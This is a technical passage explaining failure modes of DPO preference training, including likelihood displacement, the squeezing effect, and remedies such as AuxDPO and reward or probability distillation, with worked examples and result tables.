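The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 40%, the rejected answer 40% and all other answers 20%. After training, these probabilities are 20%, 2% and 78%. The reward gap is now log 10, about 2.3, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.10. But the chosen answer has lost half its probability, and the answers that nobody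 compared have nearly four times as much as before.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls even as the loss falls. They describe it as benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Other researchers had attributed the effect to limited model capacity, to interactions between many examples or tokens, or to earlier fine-tuning. To exclude most of these causes, the team trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

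| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | other spellings of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes", and another spelling of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | "yes" and "Yeah", and other spellings of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "Yes" |
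| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other spellings of "Sure" |

When the two answers were opposites, the probability went to harmless variants, such as "yes" in lower case. When the answers were near-synonyms, much of it went to words with the opposite meaning. The results were similar when the researchers skipped the earlier fine-tuning, and when they used IPO, another direct method.

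Updates to the unembedding matrix alone can't explain the fall in the chosen answer's probability. If the layers beneath it are frozen and answers are one token long, a step raises the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to 1 − p(chosen) + p(rejected), which is always positive. The fall must come from updates to those layers, which move the hidden representation towards the chosen token's unembedding row and away from the rejected token's.

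Suppose the rows for three words lie along one direction, with "Yes" at 1.5, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden representation by −1 − (−2) = 1, towards "Yes". This raises the score of "Yes" by 1.5 and lowers the scores of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but both fall relative to "Yes". In general, this movement lowers the chosen token's score when its row has a larger inner product with the rejected row than with itself. The direct update to the chosen token's row raises that score, so the net result depends on which effect is larger.

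### Similar pairs and lost refusals

For longer answers, the similarity that matters is between hidden representations. Let H(y) be the sum of the representations just before each token of answer y. Razin, Malladi and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a pair as

H(y⁺) · H(y⁻) − H(y⁺) · H(y⁺)

The score comes from a double sum over tokens, with all the coefficients set to 1 because most were positive in practice. A high score means that lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen answer's probability, by more than the direct update to the chosen answer raises it.

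To test the score, they ranked the pairs in a preference dataset, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model with DPO on each subset. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores always had a larger fall in the chosen answers' log-probability. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits between the answers and the inner product of their final hidden representations, didn't predict the fall.

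The researchers then trained two chat models with the only goal of refusing unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. The researchers labeled refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. But on the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops were similar on the test prompts.

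Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusal rate. Adding a term to the loss that raises the chosen answers' probability also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. The filter mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either kind alone was enough to lower the refusal rate. A simpler rule that removes all such pairs might therefore have had much of the same effect. Razin, Malladi and colleagues think displacement is often benign for ordinary chat data, where DPO generally improves models.

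### Where the probability goes

A rejected answer can also take probability from answers that have little in common with it. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. A step that makes token v less likely lowers v's score by 1 − P(v) units and raises the score of every other token w by P(w) units. The likeliest token gets the biggest boost, and the softmax then takes probability from the rest. The table works out one such step, with a size of 1, for four possible answers:

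| Answer | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Lowering D's probability frees less than one percentage point, but B and C together lose more than nine points, all of which go to A. Lowering A's probability instead spreads the freed probability over the other three. The rejected answers in a fixed dataset often resemble D because people or other models wrote them, and the model being trained would rarely produce them. Answers sampled from the model itself are more like A. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason DPO works better on a model's own answers.

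They tested the idea by training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 comparisons, while tracking the probabilities of many other answers. During DPO, all the answers they tracked became less likely, while the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer gained probability. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Such tokens don't necessarily form a good answer together, and the sharper distribution may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after this kind of training.

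The tracked answers included ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen and rejected ones, which bear on the prediction about wording. Rephrasings of the chosen answers lost probability faster than the chosen answers, so the exact words mattered. But the chosen rephrasings lost probability more slowly than the rejected rephrasings and, because the reference model is fixed, ended up with a higher average implicit reward. The models had therefore learned something that carried over to reworded answers, at least on average and for prompts they had trained on.

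Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to fine-tune the model on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable when DPO lowered their probability. ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained the usual way 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four epochs of it. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47% and 60%.

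The loss does nothing to bring the probability back. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model with a separate weight for every answer, trained on data in which no answer appears in more than one pair. It proves that the DPO loss approaches its minimum whenever the total probability of the rejected answers goes to zero and every chosen answer keeps some probability, however little. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to answers that appear nowhere in the data. Changing β affects how fast training approaches such a solution but doesn't rule it out.

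They also studied a toy language model that ignores word order. If the chosen answer is "the answer is yes" and the rejected one is "the answer is no", the shared words cancel, so training only raises the weight of "yes" and lowers that of "no". With enough training, nearly all the probability goes to "yes yes yes yes", and the chosen answer's probability approaches zero. Real language models take account of word order, so they won't necessarily reach this result. Training approaches one of the solutions that the theorem shows the loss permits, and implicit bias determines which one.

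Later work has extended the analysis of squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds it in models that process images and text, when the rejected answer is already unlikely under the model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply, and proposes an existing training method that penalises curvature. *SPS* (2026) carries the argument from single tokens to whole answers in reinforcement learning, so squeezing can also affect RLHF. However, policy gradient methods mostly lower the probability of answers that the policy has just written, which are seldom as improbable as D.

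When DPO leaves the rejected answer more probable than the chosen one, Yang, Zhang and colleagues add a constraint that favours the chosen answer in absolute terms. The constraint still compares only two answers, so on its own it wouldn't stop both from losing probability to a third.

### Extra variables for a limited model

Displacement can occur even when the language model is able to express the true reward. AuxDPO, the method of Gopalan and colleagues, is meant for the case where it can't, and DPO settles for whichever expressible reward best fits the most frequent comparisons. AuxDPO gives every training answer an adjustable number δ and adds it to the implicit reward in the loss:

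−log σ(r(x, y⁺) + δ⁺ − r(x, y⁻) − δ⁻)

Without a restriction, the δ values could fit all the comparisons by themselves and the language model would learn nothing. The method therefore penalises the squared length of the average of δ · ∇log π_ref(y|x) over the training answers. If this average is zero and β is large enough to keep the optimal language model close to the reference, the δ values can absorb only the part of the reward that doesn't affect which language model is optimal.

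In the earlier example with three answers, the true rewards were 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, and the one-weight language model could express only rewards of the form (t, −t, 0). The restriction requires A and B to have the same δ. With δ = 1.5 for both, δ = 0 for C and t = −0.5, all three reward differences match the true ones. The result no longer depends on which pair people compared most often, and the negative t moves the model towards B, the best answer. For large β, RLHF reaches the same solution. With β = 1, the model still moves in the right direction, but only about half as far as with RLHF.

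Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, and the model trained with DPO answered 27.1%. DPOP, a variant of DPO with an extra term to keep the chosen answers probable, reached 32.6%, and AuxDPO reached 39.3%. AuxDPO also had higher preference accuracy than DPO in all their tests, which used three language models.

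These gains are large, but they may not come from correcting misspecification. A language model usually has far more weights than there are training answers. If the gradients for those answers are linearly independent, the restriction holds exactly only when every δ is zero, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. In practice the restriction is only a penalty, so δ can still account for part of each comparison and reduce how much the language model is updated. The gains could then come from smaller updates on pairs that are noisy or hard to fit. Measuring how far the δ values violate the restriction after training would help decide between these explanations.

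### Teaching the policy with an explicit reward model

Fisch and colleagues use distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. They first train an explicit reward model on the comparisons, then train the language model so that its implicit reward gap for each pair matches the explicit one. The loss is the squared difference between the two gaps. Because the target gap is finite, the loss doesn't keep falling as the language model's gap grows.

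But a target gap doesn't determine the two answers' total probability. In the example at the start of this section, a chosen answer at 20% and a rejected one at 2% give a gap of 2.3, and so do 80% and 8%. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation reaches the same optimum as RLHF, but their proof assumes training pairs that cover every possible answer. Because the explicit reward model may itself be wrong, they also propose a penalty equal to the average of log[π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)] over answers drawn from the reference model. This penalty becomes large if the policy gives very little probability to answers that the reference model often produces. In their experiments on summaries, these methods did about as well as DPO on unbiased data and better on data where the researchers had made length a misleading cue.

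Zhang and colleagues distil probabilities instead of rewards. If the explicit reward model gives the chosen answer a 70% chance of winning, the language model learns to predict 70% instead of 100%. If its prediction rises above 70%, the update pushes it back down. The method can also mix these soft targets with the original labels.

They compared the methods on Pythia-2.8B, with their golden reward model as the judge. The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the dataset's chosen answers, with different shares of the training labels flipped:

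| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 |
| Reward distillation | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% | 1.54 |
| Probability distillation | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 |

Iterative DPO here means three rounds of online DPO, with an explicit reward model choosing among eight new answers per prompt. With about 2,500 test prompts, each figure has a sampling error of roughly 1 point, so the first-column difference between DPO and reward distillation could be chance. Probability distillation has a larger lead, and less confident labels alone don't explain it, because two methods that soften every label by the same amount scored only 54.7% and 58.3% without flipped labels.

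With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO did much worse than the other methods, and it got worse with each round, going from 19.3% to 12.8% to 11.3%. Its answers beat the starting model's only 17% of the time, so training had made the model worse. A reward model trained on such labels learns little about real preferences. Picking the best and worst of eight answers selects for whatever the reward model did learn, and iterative DPO then treats each pick as certain, whereas distillation preserves the reward model's uncertainty.

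The gains were smaller with larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, probability distillation had a length-controlled win rate of 17.6% with Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and 19.3% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.2% for DPO. Zhang and colleagues took most of the baseline results from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of these gaps.

### The explicit form or fresh samples?

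Iterative DPO differs from DPO in two ways: it uses an explicit reward model, and it trains on new answers from the policy. Swamy and colleagues' gain from online DPO also combined both changes. Zhang and colleagues separated them by running iterative DPO with an implicit reward model, taken from the policy, as the labeller:

| Answers used in training | Implicit reward only | With an explicit reward model |
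|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 63.3% (DPO) | 68.0% (probability distillation) |
| Fresh samples | 66.8% | 72.7% |

The explicit reward model adds 4.7 points on the original comparisons and 5.9 points on fresh samples. Fresh samples add 3.5 points with the implicit labeller and 4.7 with the explicit one. On these figures, the explicit form adds slightly more than fresh samples do.

The comparison in the bottom row is the best evidence for the explicit form, because only the source of the labels changed. An implicit teacher also gave worse results than an explicit one in distillation. The top row is weaker evidence, since distillation changes both the reward's form and the type of label. Soft labels help somewhat on their own, raising the win rate in iterative training from 72.7% to 74.3%. The golden reward and the unequal learning rates may also favour the explicit form here, as in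 Zhang and colleagues' accuracy tests.

As Zhang and colleagues argue, fresh samples can't add information about preferences, because the reward model that labels them was trained on the original comparisons. But they do add information about the policy. If training on "No" over "Never" has moved probability to "Yes", then "Yes" will appear among the next samples, and a good reward model can pick it as the worst. DPO then lowers the probability of an answer that the policy often produces, which also avoids the worst of the squeezing effect. Distillation on the original pairs never scores "Yes".

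This repair needs a labeller other than the policy, because a policy that has drifted towards "Yes" also gives "Yes" a positive implicit reward. An explicit reward model doesn't have this problem, which may be why the two changes work better together than either does alone. But Zhang and colleagues compared these labellers by win rate and didn't track where the probability went, so the explicit labeller may have detected displaced probability or may only have ranked the new answers more accurately.
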